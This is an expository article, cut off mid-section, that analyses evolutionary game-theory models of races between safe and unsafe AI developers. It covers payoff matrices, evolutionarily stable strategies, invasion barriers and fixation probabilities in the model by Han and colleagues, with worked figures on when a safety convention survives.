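# Can a few unsafe developers overturn a safe convention? Invasion analysis in evolutionary models of AI races

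## How the models describe a race between safe and unsafe developers

Evolutionary models of AI races describe mathematically how safety practices spread among the companies, laboratories and states that develop AI. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which require time and money, or skips them and moves faster at the risk of a disaster. Developers tend to copy rivals who do well rather than work out the best policy from first principles, so some practices become common and others disappear.

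Invasion analysis is used here to test whether a few developers who skip precautions can overturn a convention of taking them. A *convention* is a practice that all, or nearly all, members of a population follow, and in a *safe convention* that practice is taking precautions. A *mutant*, a term borrowed from biology, is a member who does something else. An *invasion* happens when mutants do better than the developers around them, others copy them, and the new practice spreads.

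A safety norm can hold among most developers and still leave a few outside it. The norm survives if those few gain nothing by cutting corners, but if they win the market, the careful developers have a reason to follow. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, raised this danger in February 2026 when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the previous policy, the company had committed to bringing its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

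That is an invasion argument stated in words. Whether it holds depends on how much the developers who cut corners gain, how much they risk, and who copies whom, so a model has to specify each of these with a number or a rule.

### Copying in place of calculation

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to analyse contests between animals. Classical game theory studies players who reason about what their opponents will do and pick the best reply. In the evolutionary version, animals inherit their behaviour, and those whose behaviour works well leave more descendants. The same mathematics can be applied to companies because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, the "evolution" can be cultural. In the AI race models, it is the spread of practices by imitation.

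In these models, a *strategy* is a fixed rule of behaviour, such as "always take precautions", and a *payoff* is what a strategy earns against a given opponent. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so average payoff plays the role that reproductive fitness plays in biology. Game theory applies because a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. For example, a careful laboratory that does well among careful rivals may fail among reckless ones.

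The copying works as follows. Take a population of Z developers in which any one is equally likely to race against any other. Average each developer's payoff over the rivals it might meet. Now pick a developer A and a possible role model B, with average payoffs $f_A$ and $f_B$. A switches to B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where β, the *selection intensity*, sets how strongly payoff differences matter. If A and B earn the same, the chance is one half. With β = 0.1, A copies a rival who earns 10 points more with probability 0.73, and a rival who earns 10 points less with probability 0.27. So developers do sometimes copy a loser. At β = 0 they copy at random.

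Once every developer uses the same strategy, imitation can no longer change the population because there is no other strategy to copy. The AI race models therefore include *mutation*, a small probability that a developer drops its strategy and adopts another at random. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) describes the same mechanism for a general coordination problem. Mutation supplies the first unsafe developer in an all-safe population. The models don't include a reason for that developer's switch, which could be a mistake, an experiment or a change of management.

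One reason to model AI companies as copying more successful rivals is that copying requires little knowledge. A developer only has to notice that a rival is doing better, without knowing the probability of disaster or the size of the prize. But large companies also plan, and a company that foresaw the whole industry following it into unsafe development might hold back for that reason. A developer that only copies cannot do this, because it considers only current payoffs.

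### The 2020 race model

Most of the work on this question goes back to one model, which Han, Pereira and colleagues presented in *To Regulate or Not*, a 2019 preprint published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. The preprint was about "the race for AI supremacy", while the published subtitle refers more modestly, and aptly, to "an idealised AI race". Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had AI models play a version of the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, say the game is useful because it gives researchers control. It leaves out most of what a real company is, but this lets them change a single condition and see what follows.

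Two developers race to complete a fixed number of development steps. The model has seven parameters, listed below with the values Han and colleagues mostly use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| W | steps needed to win; a safe developer completes one per round | 100 in short races, 1,000,000 in long ones |
| b | market income that the two developers divide in each round | 4 |
| B | prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
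| c | cost of taking precautions, per round | 1 |
| s | speed of a developer who skips precautions, when a safe one moves at speed 1 | 1.5 |
| $p_r$ | probability that a developer who is always unsafe loses all its gains to a setback | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| $p_{fo}$ | probability that unsafe work comes to light in a given round | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Before detection is taken into account, the two developers divide b each round in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer also pays c. Two safe developers therefore earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each because neither pays for precautions. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. A developer therefore earns more in the round by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*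 (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used the same four payoffs in a race played by human participants.

Detection changes the round a little. An unsafe developer whose conduct comes to light earns nothing from the market in that round, and a rival who escapes detection, or who was safe all along, takes the whole of b. Writing $\pi_{SU}$ for what a safe developer earns in a round against an unsafe one, and so on, the per-round incomes are

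$$\pi_{SS}=\tfrac{b}{2}-c,\qquad \pi_{SU}=(1-p_{fo})\tfrac{b}{s+1}+p_{fo}\,b-c$$

$$\pi_{US}=(1-p_{fo})\tfrac{sb}{s+1},\qquad \pi_{UU}=(1-p_{fo}^2)\tfrac{b}{2}$$

The first developer to finish wins the prize, and two who finish together split it. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs W/s, where s is its speed. At the usual values, that is about 67 rounds instead of 100. An unsafe developer therefore always beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, whether its speed is 1.01 or 3.

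The strategies in the original paper are AS, which takes precautions in every round; AU, which never does; and CS, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues express every payoff as an average per round, and their matrix is easiest to follow if you work out how many rounds each race lasts.

Two AS developers run for W rounds and share the prize, so each gets B/2W per round on top of its market income. An AU developer facing AS finishes in W/s rounds and wins the whole prize, worth sB/W per round, while the AS developer gets only its market income. Two AU developers also finish in W/s rounds but share the prize, so each gets sB/2W per round. In both cases, the AU developer's prize and market income are multiplied by 1 − $p_r$ to account for the chance of losing them.

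CS behaves exactly like AS when its rival is safe. Against AU it plays one safe round and then switches, but the round it spent being careful has already put it behind, and since both now move at the same speed it never catches up. It loses the prize and keeps a somewhat better market income than AS would have had. In full, with the row showing whose payoff it is and the column showing the rival:

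$$
\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & \text{AS} & \text{AU} & \text{CS}\\ \hline
\text{AS} & \frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS} & \pi_{SU} & \frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS}\\
\text{AU} & (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\pi_{US}\right) & (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\pi_{UU}\right) & (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{s}{W}\left(\pi_{US}+\left(\frac{W}{s}-1\right)\pi_{UU}\right)\right)\\
\text{CS} & \frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS} & \frac{s}{W}\left(\pi_{SU}+\left(\frac{W}{s}-1\right)\pi_{UU}\right) & \frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS}
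\end{array}
$$

In the bottom row, CS plays unsafe for nearly all of its race against AU, yet its payoff carries no discount for disaster. This fits a follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), in which the risk depends on the corners that the winning team cut. In a short race, the sum at stake is too small for the discount to matter.

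### Short races and long ones

Han and colleagues classify races by comparing B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, with b, the income from one round. In the *early regime*, B/W is far above b. Supremacy arrives soon, and almost all of a developer's potential gain is in the prize. In the *late regime*, B/W is far below b. The finish is so distant that the prize hardly counts, and developers depend on what they earn from the market each round. If B is 10,000 and b is 4, a race of 100 rounds has a B/W of 100 and is early, while a race of a million rounds has a B/W of 0.01 and is late. Because the regimes are defined by this ratio, a long race for an enormous prize can still count as early.

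The worry about corner-cutters setting the pace belongs mainly to the early regime, and there the matrix becomes very simple. Drop the market terms, which are tiny next to the prize, and measure everything in units of B/W. One quantity then governs the game, the *risk-adjusted speed*:

$$q=(1-p_r)\,s$$

This is the speed of unsafe development, discounted by the chance that disaster wipes out the gains. At s = 1.5, it is 1.2 when the disaster risk is 0.2, 0.6 when the risk is 0.6, and 0.15 when the risk is 0.9. The table below shows the full matrix at a disaster risk of 0.6, with W = 100 and no detection, alongside the reduced form.

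| Developer and rival | Full payoff | In units of B/W | Reduced form |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe against safe | 51.0 | 0.510 | 1/2 |
| safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0 |
| unsafe against safe | 61.0 | 0.610 | q = 0.6 |
| unsafe against unsafe | 30.8 | 0.308 | q/2 = 0.3 |

The approximation is accurate to about 1% of B/W. CS does not need a separate row because its payoff against AU is 2.0, or 0.02 in units of B/W, which makes it almost indistinguishable from AS in a short race. Conditional strategies make a real difference only in other versions of the game.

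Two of the seven parameters, the cost of precautions (c) and the probability of detection, have dropped out. In a short race, the delay caused by safety work discourages developers from doing it, while its cost has almost no effect. A subsidy covering all of c would add 1 to a payoff of 51 and leave the safe developer just as far behind an unsafe one in the race. Even if unsafe work were detected in every round, an unsafe developer would still collect 60 against a safe rival in the example above, because a detected developer loses that round's sales but not the prize. The follow-up on incentives and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) both leave detection out of the matrix for short races.

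The model does not include a regulator who can disqualify an unsafe winner, so its result that detection is irrelevant may not apply to real oversight.

The reduced form also has limits among the models that descend from the 2020 paper. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the prize is 100 and a race lasts nine rounds on average, so the prize per round is about 11, less than three times b. At that ratio, market income is large enough to matter, and the zero in the table is only a rough approximation.

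### When all-safe is better than all-unsafe

Before asking whether unsafe developers can take over, it helps to know whether anyone would be worse off if they did. Han and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe. In the reduced form the first pays each developer 1/2 and the second pays q/2, so all-safe is better when q is below 1. Writing out q gives (1 − $p_r$)s < 1, and therefore

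$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.33. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed the threshold rises to 0.5, and at triple speed to 0.67. The market terms barely move it: keeping them in, with W = 100 and no detection, gives 0.338. Nor does the number of competitors matter. The paper's appendix repeats the derivation for races among any number of teams and reaches the same formula for the early regime. (In the late regime speed drops out of the threshold altogether.)

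Above the threshold, developers earn less if unsafe development takes over, which is why invasion is a concern there. At a disaster risk of 0.6, for instance, each developer earns 0.5 under the safe convention and would earn 0.3 if everyone cut corners. Below the threshold, developers in the model earn more if they are all unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there would lose useful innovation.

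I would not lean on that warning too heavily, and two features of the accounting show why.

"Social welfare" in the paper means the average payoff of the developers, so it excludes harm to customers or bystanders. The threshold also depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones but finish sooner, so dividing the prize by fewer rounds gives a larger payoff. This treats a team that finishes early as if it could immediately start another race just as valuable. If payoffs are counted per race instead, the average payoff in the early regime is (1 − $p_r$)B/2 when both developers are unsafe and B/2 when both are safe, so all-unsafe is worse at any disaster risk above zero.

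### What the model leaves out

The 2020 model assumes that all developers have the same resources, pay the same cost for precautions and gain the same speed by skipping them. Real developers differ widely in money, staff and computing power, and later models include such differences.

Cutting corners on safety is also the only way to go faster in the model. A safe laboratory cannot make up the lost time with better researchers, more computing power or a good idea, which is why the table contains a zero. If safe developers had some chance of winning anyway, the zero would become a positive number and they would gain less by switching to unsafe work. The model also assumes that unsafe work never slows a developer down unless it causes a disaster. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conduct, once detected, might lengthen the race, and that a goal such as human-level AI may require several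 races with different time-scales, whereas the model has only one.

Readers who care about AI risk are most likely to be troubled by the simplification that a disaster mostly harms the developer who causes it. An unsafe developer risks its own gains, and a safe rival loses nothing if disaster strikes. Han and colleagues test this simplification in their appendix by letting a disaster also destroy a fraction γ of the safe rival's payoff, from none at γ = 0 to all at γ = 1. In the early regime, the conditions don't change at all because, as the reduced table shows, a safe developer who meets an unsafe one has already lost the race and has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy.

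This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the appendix leaves the payoff between two unsafe developers unchanged, which assumes that together they run no greater risk of disaster than one does alone. If each could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, each would earn (1 − $p_r$)²s/2 in units of B/W. The risk above which all-safe is better would then fall from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/√s, or from 0.33 to 0.18 at s = 1.5.

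## When a safe convention is evolutionarily stable, and how large a minority it can withstand

Above a disaster risk of 1 − 1/s, developers in the race model earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe. That doesn't guarantee that a safe convention will last, because a developer that copies its rivals ignores what the whole population earns. The usual test of whether a convention lasts comes from the study of animal conflict, where the same problem arises.

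### The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy

Many animals with dangerous weapons settle disputes by ritual and seldom injure each other. Maynard Smith and George Price explained this by the risk to an individual that breaks the convention, whereas the common explanation, as Maynard Smith recounts in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), had been that serious fighting would endanger the species. In a population that fights by ritual but retaliates against any animal that escalates, an animal that escalates too readily runs a greater risk of serious injury than its neighbours, so the ritual survives whether or not it benefits the species.

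A strategy that resists mutants in this way is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff to a player who uses X against a rival who uses Y. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

$$E(I,I)>E(J,I)$$

or

$$E(I,I)=E(J,I)\quad\text{and}\quad E(I,J)>E(J,J)$$

While mutants are rare, nearly every rival uses I, so the relative success of I and J depends mainly on how well each does against I. If I does better, the mutants decline. If the two tie, I must do better than J against J for the mutants to decline.

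A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker condition than an ESS. Two players who both use I are in a Nash equilibrium if neither could get a higher payoff by switching alone. A switch may leave the payoff unchanged, and the definition sets no further condition for that case. In a *strict* Nash equilibrium, any switch by one player lowers that player's payoff. Every strategy that forms a strict Nash equilibrium with itself is an ESS, and every ESS forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but neither converse holds.

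The hawk–dove contest, an example in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Evolutionarily stable strategy*, has an ESS that is not strict. Two animals compete for a reward. A hawk always beats a dove, two doves share the reward, and two hawks share it but suffer damage. If the damage is large enough, the stable outcome is a mixture of hawk and dove behaviour. Both behaviours earn the same against that mixture, so its stability depends on the second condition.

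### Both conventions can be stable

In the reduced form of the early regime, a safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns q and q/2. If AS and AU are the only strategies, AS meets the first ESS condition when 1/2 is greater than q, which means

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{2s}$$

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.67. It rises to 0.75 if skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and to 0.83 if it triples it. (These thresholds, and the other figures below that carry no attribution, are calculations from the 2020 payoff matrix.)

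If q is 1/2, the two strategies tie against a safe rival. Two safe developers are then in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching. But AS fails the second condition, because against an unsafe rival it earns 0 while AU earns 1/4. A few unsafe developers would earn as much as safe ones against safe rivals, whom they would face in most races, and more against unsafe rivals, so unsafe development would spread.

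The threshold is high because a lone unsafe developer among safe rivals wins the whole prize instead of half, and wins it sooner. Even with a speed advantage of only 1%, AS is stable only if the disaster risk exceeds 0.50, although all-safe is better than all-unsafe once the risk exceeds 0.01. Most of the gap between these two thresholds comes from the assumption that the faster developer always wins.

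AU is also stable. Against an unsafe rival, AU earns q/2, which is positive unless disaster is certain, while a safe developer loses the race and earns nothing. When market income is included again, with W = 100 and no detection, AU remains an ESS until the disaster risk reaches 0.99. A single developer who adopts precautions in an unsafe industry therefore earns less than its rivals, even where every developer would be better off if all of them adopted precautions.

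So above 0.67 the model has two stable conventions. Maynard Smith pointed out that a game may have more than one ESS, and that the initial composition of the population then determines which one it reaches. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, suggests thinking of an ESS among people as "a convention or an established code of conduct". That fits the race model well, because developers here keep to safety or corner-cutting when the others do.

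### How practices spread in a very large population

The ESS conditions compare payoffs when mutants are rare, but they don't describe how the mix of strategies changes over time, a frequent criticism according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described this change with what is now called the *replicator equation*. In a population large enough for chance effects to average out, the growth rate of each strategy's share equals the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff.

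Let x be the share of unsafe developers. A safe developer meets a safe rival with probability 1 − x and an unsafe one with probability x, so the average payoffs are

$$f_S=\frac{1-x}{2},\qquad f_U=(1-x)q+x\frac{q}{2}=q\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

With only two strategies, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(f_U-f_S)$$

The unsafe share grows when unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either practice is rare, because few developers are then available to copy or to switch.

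Taylor and Jonker had reproduction in mind, but they also allowed for individuals who switch to strategies that are doing well. Weibull reviews several models of learning that lead to the replicator equation. In one, by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, people whose earnings fall short of their aspirations imitate somebody at random, and the population approximately follows the equation over limited periods. The copying rule in the AI race model leads to a similar equation when the population is very large and there is no mutation. It replaces the payoff difference $f_U$ − $f_S$ with tanh(β($f_U$ − $f_S$)/2), which always has the same sign as the difference, so the population moves in the same direction but at a different speed.

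When the disaster risk is 0.6, q is also 0.6. If 1% of developers are unsafe, they earn 0.597 on average and the safe ones earn 0.495, so others start to copy them. When half the population is unsafe, the payoffs are 0.45 and 0.25. Everyone now earns less than at the start, but a developer gains even more by switching to unsafe development. Eventually all developers are unsafe and earn 0.3, down from 0.5 when all were safe. The race between AS and AU is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever q lies between 1/2 and 1, and Weibull gives the Prisoner's Dilemma as a case where imitation lowers the average payoff.

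With a disaster risk of 0.7, whether unsafe developers spread depends on how many there are at the start. If 10% are unsafe, they earn 0.428 against 0.450 for the safe ones, and their share falls. If 25% are unsafe, they earn 0.394 against 0.375, and their share grows.

### The invasion barrier

The two practices therefore earn the same at some share between 10% and 25%. This share is the *invasion barrier*. Weibull defines an ESS as a strategy with a positive barrier against each possible mutant strategy, so that it earns more than the mutants whenever their share is below the barrier. *Evolutionary games on graphs* likewise states that an ESS resists invasion only until the mutants reach a critical frequency. An ESS can therefore be very fragile, since a strategy that withstands mutants only up to a share of 0.1% meets the definition, just as one that withstands them up to 80% does.

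To find the barrier in the race model, ask when safe developers earn more than unsafe ones:

$$\frac{1-x}{2}>q\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

Multiply both sides by 2:

$$1-x>2q-qx$$

Then collect the terms in x on the right:

$$1-2q>x(1-q)$$

For q below 1, dividing by 1 − q gives the largest unsafe share that the safe convention can withstand:

$$x^*=\frac{1-2q}{1-q}$$

The barrier is positive only when q is below 1/2, which agrees with the ESS condition. It exists because the relative payoff from cutting corners rises as more developers do it. With each additional unsafe rival, a safe developer loses its entire share of a prize, worth 1/2, while an unsafe developer loses only the difference between winning outright and sharing, worth q/2.

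The table gives the barrier at s = 1.5. Its last column shows the share of developers in an unsafe convention who would have to adopt precautions before copying would favour safety. That share is 1 − x*, or q/(1 − q).

| Disaster risk | q | Unsafe share that a safe convention withstands | Safe share needed to overturn an unsafe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | none | impossible |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 18% | 82% |
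| 0.75 | 0.375 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 82% | 18% |

Using the full payoffs for a race of 100 rounds without detection raises the three barriers at 0.70, 0.78 and 0.90 by only about one percentage point. The barrier is far more sensitive to speed. At a disaster risk of 0.8, a safe convention withstands an unsafe share of up to 57% if unsafe developers move at 1.5 times the safe speed, 33% at twice the safe speed, and none at 2.5 times. A new technique that let unsafe developers work faster could make a safe convention unstable even if the disaster risk stayed the same and no developer had yet changed its practice.

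Counting payoffs per race instead of per round also changes the barrier, because 1 − $p_r$ then replaces q in the formula. AS would be stable at any speed if the disaster risk were above 0.5, and at a risk of 0.70 it would withstand a share of unsafe developers of up to 57% instead of 18%. The larger barrier is more appropriate for a single decisive race.

An unsafe developer may skip precautions in only some of its races. If a mutant does so in half of them, chosen at random, twice as many mutants are needed to produce the same number of unsafe entries, so the barrier is twice as high, up to a limit of 100%. A mutant that always skips precautions faces the lowest barrier, so x* is a safe limit for all these mutants, however often they skip precautions. Game theorists call a single limit that works against every mutant a *uniform* invasion barrier. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player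 Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022) notes that every ESS in a two-player game has one, but cites a four-player game in which an ESS does not.

If the unsafe minority is below the barrier, the population returns to the safe convention under the replicator equation. In *Uniform barriers and evolutionarily stable sets*, Bomze states the general result that an ESS is asymptotically stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small enough disturbance. Taylor and Jonker showed that with three strategies, a population may also return to a state that is not an ESS. With two strategies, such as AS and AU, they found that a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable.

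### Two situations inside the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues divide the early regime into three zones by disaster risk. In the *innovation zone*, where the risk is below 1 − 1/s, developers earn more if all are unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. In the *compliance zone*, where the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), they earn more if all are safe, and safe development prevails in the long run. The *dilemma zone* lies between these thresholds, which are 0.33 and 0.78 when s = 1.5. Developers there would earn more if all were safe, but selection favours unsafe development. This is the zone where Han and colleagues recommend regulation.

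The ESS threshold of 0.67 falls inside the dilemma zone and divides it in two.

| Disaster risk at s = 1.5 | Published zone | What happens to an unsafe minority in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | innovation | it spreads, whatever its size |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | dilemma | it spreads, whatever its size |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | dilemma | it spreads only if it exceeds a barrier of between 0 and 50% |
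| above 0.78 | compliance | it dies out, since the barrier is above 50% |

Han and colleagues set the zone's upper boundary by risk-dominance, a test of which of two conventions is likelier to replace the other. In this game the boundary falls exactly where the barrier is 50%. At disaster risks between 0.67 and 0.78, a safe convention can therefore withstand a small unsafe minority, but the unsafe convention is still likelier to replace it than the reverse. The paper illustrates the dilemma zone with a disaster risk of 0.6, where no safe convention is stable. The same is true across three quarters of the zone's range of disaster risk, at any speed.

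The distinction matters for policy because a temporary measure can work in one part of the zone and not in the other. Suppose that 70 of every 100 developers agree to take precautions and the other 30 refuse. At a disaster risk of 0.75, the signatories earn 0.350 on average and the holdouts 0.319, so the holdouts have a reason to copy the signatories, and the agreement grows without further enforcement. At a risk of 0.70, the signatories still earn 0.350 but the holdouts earn 0.383, and the agreement shrinks unless something brings the unsafe share below 18%. A subsidy, a period of strict inspection or public pressure might do that and then end.

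At a disaster risk of 0.6, a temporary measure has no lasting effect. An agreement that 99% of developers join would collapse once enforcement ended, because the remaining 1% would earn more than everybody else. Only a lasting change in the payoffs can sustain the safe convention. A regulator could reduce the speed of unsafe development from 1.5 times the safe speed to less than 1.25 times, or charge developers for unsafe work. With the full payoffs, a lone unsafe developer earns 61 per round and its safe rivals earn 51, so the charge would have to exceed 10 per round, or about 7% of the prize over a whole race. At exactly that level the barrier is still zero, so a regulator who expected several holdouts would need to charge more.

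The argument that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace for the rest therefore depends on where in the dilemma zone the race falls. A single such developer is enough in the lower part, but in the upper part it takes a group larger than the barrier, and the number of careless developers matters as much as how careless they are.

Because both conventions are stable, regulation could also matter in the compliance zone, where Han and colleagues expect it to have no effect. Their conclusion concerns long-run behaviour in a finite population, in which random copying and mutation eventually move developers from one convention to the other. In a very large population that begins unsafe, imitation alone would never bring developers to the safe convention. Even at a disaster risk of 0.9, more than 18% of developers would have to adopt precautions before the rest had a reason to follow,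 and regulation could get that first group to do so.

A regulator would find it hard to know which case it faced because, as Han acknowledges, data on the risks and gains of unsafe development are usually missing at an early stage. Small errors matter a lot near the threshold. If the disaster risk were estimated at 0.70, give or take 0.05, the barrier could be anything from zero to 40%. This uncertainty favours a lasting measure, at least until better estimates exist, because it would work on both sides of the threshold, while a temporary one would work only above it.

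### What the ESS test leaves out

The test considers one mutant strategy at a time and, as Weibull explains, assumes mutations are so rare that the population returns to normal before the next one arrives. But corner-cutting in an industry may come in clusters, such as when several companies face the same commercial deadline. With a disaster risk of 0.70, a single unsafe group of 10% would die out. If a second group of 10% turned unsafe before the first had shrunk, the unsafe share would be 20%, above the barrier, and both groups would profit.

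*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) develops a stricter test, in which a strategy must do better than several mutants that appear together in small shares. Only pure strategies, which involve no randomising, can pass it, so the hawk–dove mixture fails. As long as q is below 1/2, AS passes against any combination of mutants who cut corners in some or all of their races. The barrier applies to the mutants' combined unsafe share.

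Mutants may also follow rules other than "always unsafe". The conditional strategy CS earns the same as AS in a safe population, so neither of the two ESS conditions can hold between them, and AS is strictly speaking not an ESS once CS is available. CS does no harm itself, but AS has no advantage that would stop CS from becoming common, and the population's resistance to unsafe developers may change if CS spreads.

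The infinite population is the assumption that fits AI companies worst. In an industry of five developers, one company is 20% of the population, so at a disaster risk of 0.70 even a single unsafe developer exceeds the 18% barrier. In a larger population, an unsafe minority below the barrier can still grow, because developers sometimes copy a strategy that earns less. For example, if one developer in 100 is unsafe at the same disaster risk, it earns about 46 per round and the others about 50. With β = 0.1, a safe developer who compares itself with the unsafe one still copies it with probability 0.38. A run of such copying could take the unsafe share past the barrier, after which imitation would tend to increase it further.

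## The chance that one unsafe developer's practice spreads to everyone

An unsafe minority can cross the invasion barrier if enough other developers happen to copy it. The *fixation probability*, the probability that a strategy with a single user eventually spreads to the whole population, accounts for both this chance copying and payoffs.

### One copying decision at a time

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, call the race model's copying process *pairwise comparison*. Each step draws two developers at random, and the first may copy the second. Physicists know the formula for the probability of copying as the *Fermi function*. In physics, β is an inverse temperature, so a low selection intensity corresponds to a high temperature.

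A step can change the population only if the two developers have different strategies. Suppose that k of the Z developers are unsafe, and write $\Pi_{SU}$ for a safe developer's payoff against an unsafe one, and so on. No developer races against itself, so the average payoffs are

$$P_U(k)=\frac{(k-1)\Pi_{UU}+(Z-k)\Pi_{US}}{Z-1},\qquad P_S(k)=\frac{k\,\Pi_{SU}+(Z-k-1)\Pi_{SS}}{Z-1}$$

Let Δ(k) be the lead of the unsafe developers, $P_U(k)-P_S(k)$. The number of unsafe developers rises by one if the draw pairs a safe developer with an unsafe role model and the safe one copies. It falls by one in the opposite case. The probabilities are

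$$T^+(k)=\frac{k(Z-k)}{Z^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta(k)}},\qquad T^-(k)=\frac{k(Z-k)}{Z^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta(k)}}$$

The first factor is the same in both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\frac{T^-(k)}{T^+(k)}=e^{-\beta\Delta(k)}$$

With β = 0.1 and a lead of 10 points, this ratio is 0.37, so about 37 steps remove an unsafe developer for every 100 that add one.

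### From single steps to a takeover

A process that moves up or down by one at a time is a *birth–death chain*. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) derives the fixation probability for such a chain step by step. The derivation leaves out mutation, so the process can end only when no developers or all developers are unsafe.

Let $\phi_k$ be the probability that k unsafe developers eventually become Z. If there are none, they cannot spread, so $\phi_0=0$. If all are unsafe already, $\phi_Z=1$. From any number in between, the next step leads up, down or nowhere:

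$$\phi_k=T^-(k)\,\phi_{k-1}+\left(1-T^-(k)-T^+(k)\right)\phi_k+T^+(k)\,\phi_{k+1}$$

Rearranging this gives a rule for how much each additional unsafe developer improves the chance of a takeover:

$$\phi_{k+1}-\phi_k=e^{-\beta\Delta(k)}\left(\phi_k-\phi_{k-1}\right)$$

The first improvement, from zero unsafe developers to one, is the fixation probability itself. Call it ρ. The second is ρ multiplied by $e^{-\beta\Delta(1)}$, the third is ρ multiplied by $e^{-\beta(\Delta(1)+\Delta(2))}$, and so on. Together, the Z improvements must raise the probability from 0 to 1. Adding them up and solving for ρ gives

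$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}e^{-\beta\left(\Delta(1)+\dots+\Delta(i)\right)}}$$

If payoffs don't affect which practices developers copy, every term in the sum equals 1 and ρ = 1/Z, the *neutral* benchmark. Under this random copying, one of the Z developers' practices eventually displaces all the others, and each has the same chance of doing so. Selection helps the newcomer take over if its fixation probability is above 1/Z and hinders it if the probability is below 1/Z.

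When unsafe developers are ahead from the start, the early terms of the sum matter most because the later ones shrink quickly. If they are behind at first, the terms grow until the number of unsafe developers reaches the barrier, and the sum can become very large. The formula does not give how long a takeover takes, because the factor that sets the pace cancels out.

Traulsen and Hauert obtain the same formula for any birth–death chain, with the appropriate ratio in each term. Traulsen and colleagues also replaced the sums with integrals to get a shorter approximation, which agreed with simulations of 10,000 runs per case in a population of only 20. Their β is not comparable with the β in the race model, because they add up a player's payoffs over all its rivals, whereas Han and colleagues average them. The same β therefore makes payoffs count Z − 1 times as much in Traulsen and colleagues'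 model.

### Two published cases

Han and colleagues apply the formula to a race of 100 steps with a speed advantage of 1.5, a prize of 10,000, β = 0.1 and 100 developers. Unsafe work has a 0.5 probability of being discovered in each round.

At a disaster risk of 0.6, a lone unsafe developer earns 60.5 per round and its safe rivals earn 50.5. The sum begins 1 + 0.369 + 0.133 + 0.047 and comes to 1.57, which makes the fixation probability 0.635. The published diagram has almost the same value, 62.9 times the neutral chance of 0.01. (The remaining figures in this section that carry no attribution are again calculations from the 2020 payoff matrix.)

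Most failures happen early, when the lone unsafe developer copies a safe rival before anyone has copied its unsafe practice. The probability of a takeover is 0.87 with two unsafe developers and above 0.99 with five. After a failure, mutation will eventually produce another unsafe developer, and a takeover takes fewer than two attempts on average. A safe convention at this disaster risk is therefore about as weak as the ESS test suggested, although any particular unsafe developer's practice has a better than one in three chance of dying out.

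In the published example, the disaster risk is 0.9 and one of the 100 developers starts out safe. Each developer would earn 51 per round if all were safe, compared with less than 8 if all were unsafe. But the lone safe developer loses all its races and earns 1.8, while its rivals earn about 7.7. Copying favors unsafe practice until 16 developers are safe. In Han and colleagues' diagram, the chance that safe practice spreads to everyone is 0.12 times the neutral chance of 1 in 100, while the printed payoffs give about 0.09 times. By either figure, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

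This case lies in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, where safe development prevails in the long run. It prevails because unsafe practice takes over a safe industry even more rarely than safe practice takes over an unsafe one.

### Separate tests for invasion and replacement

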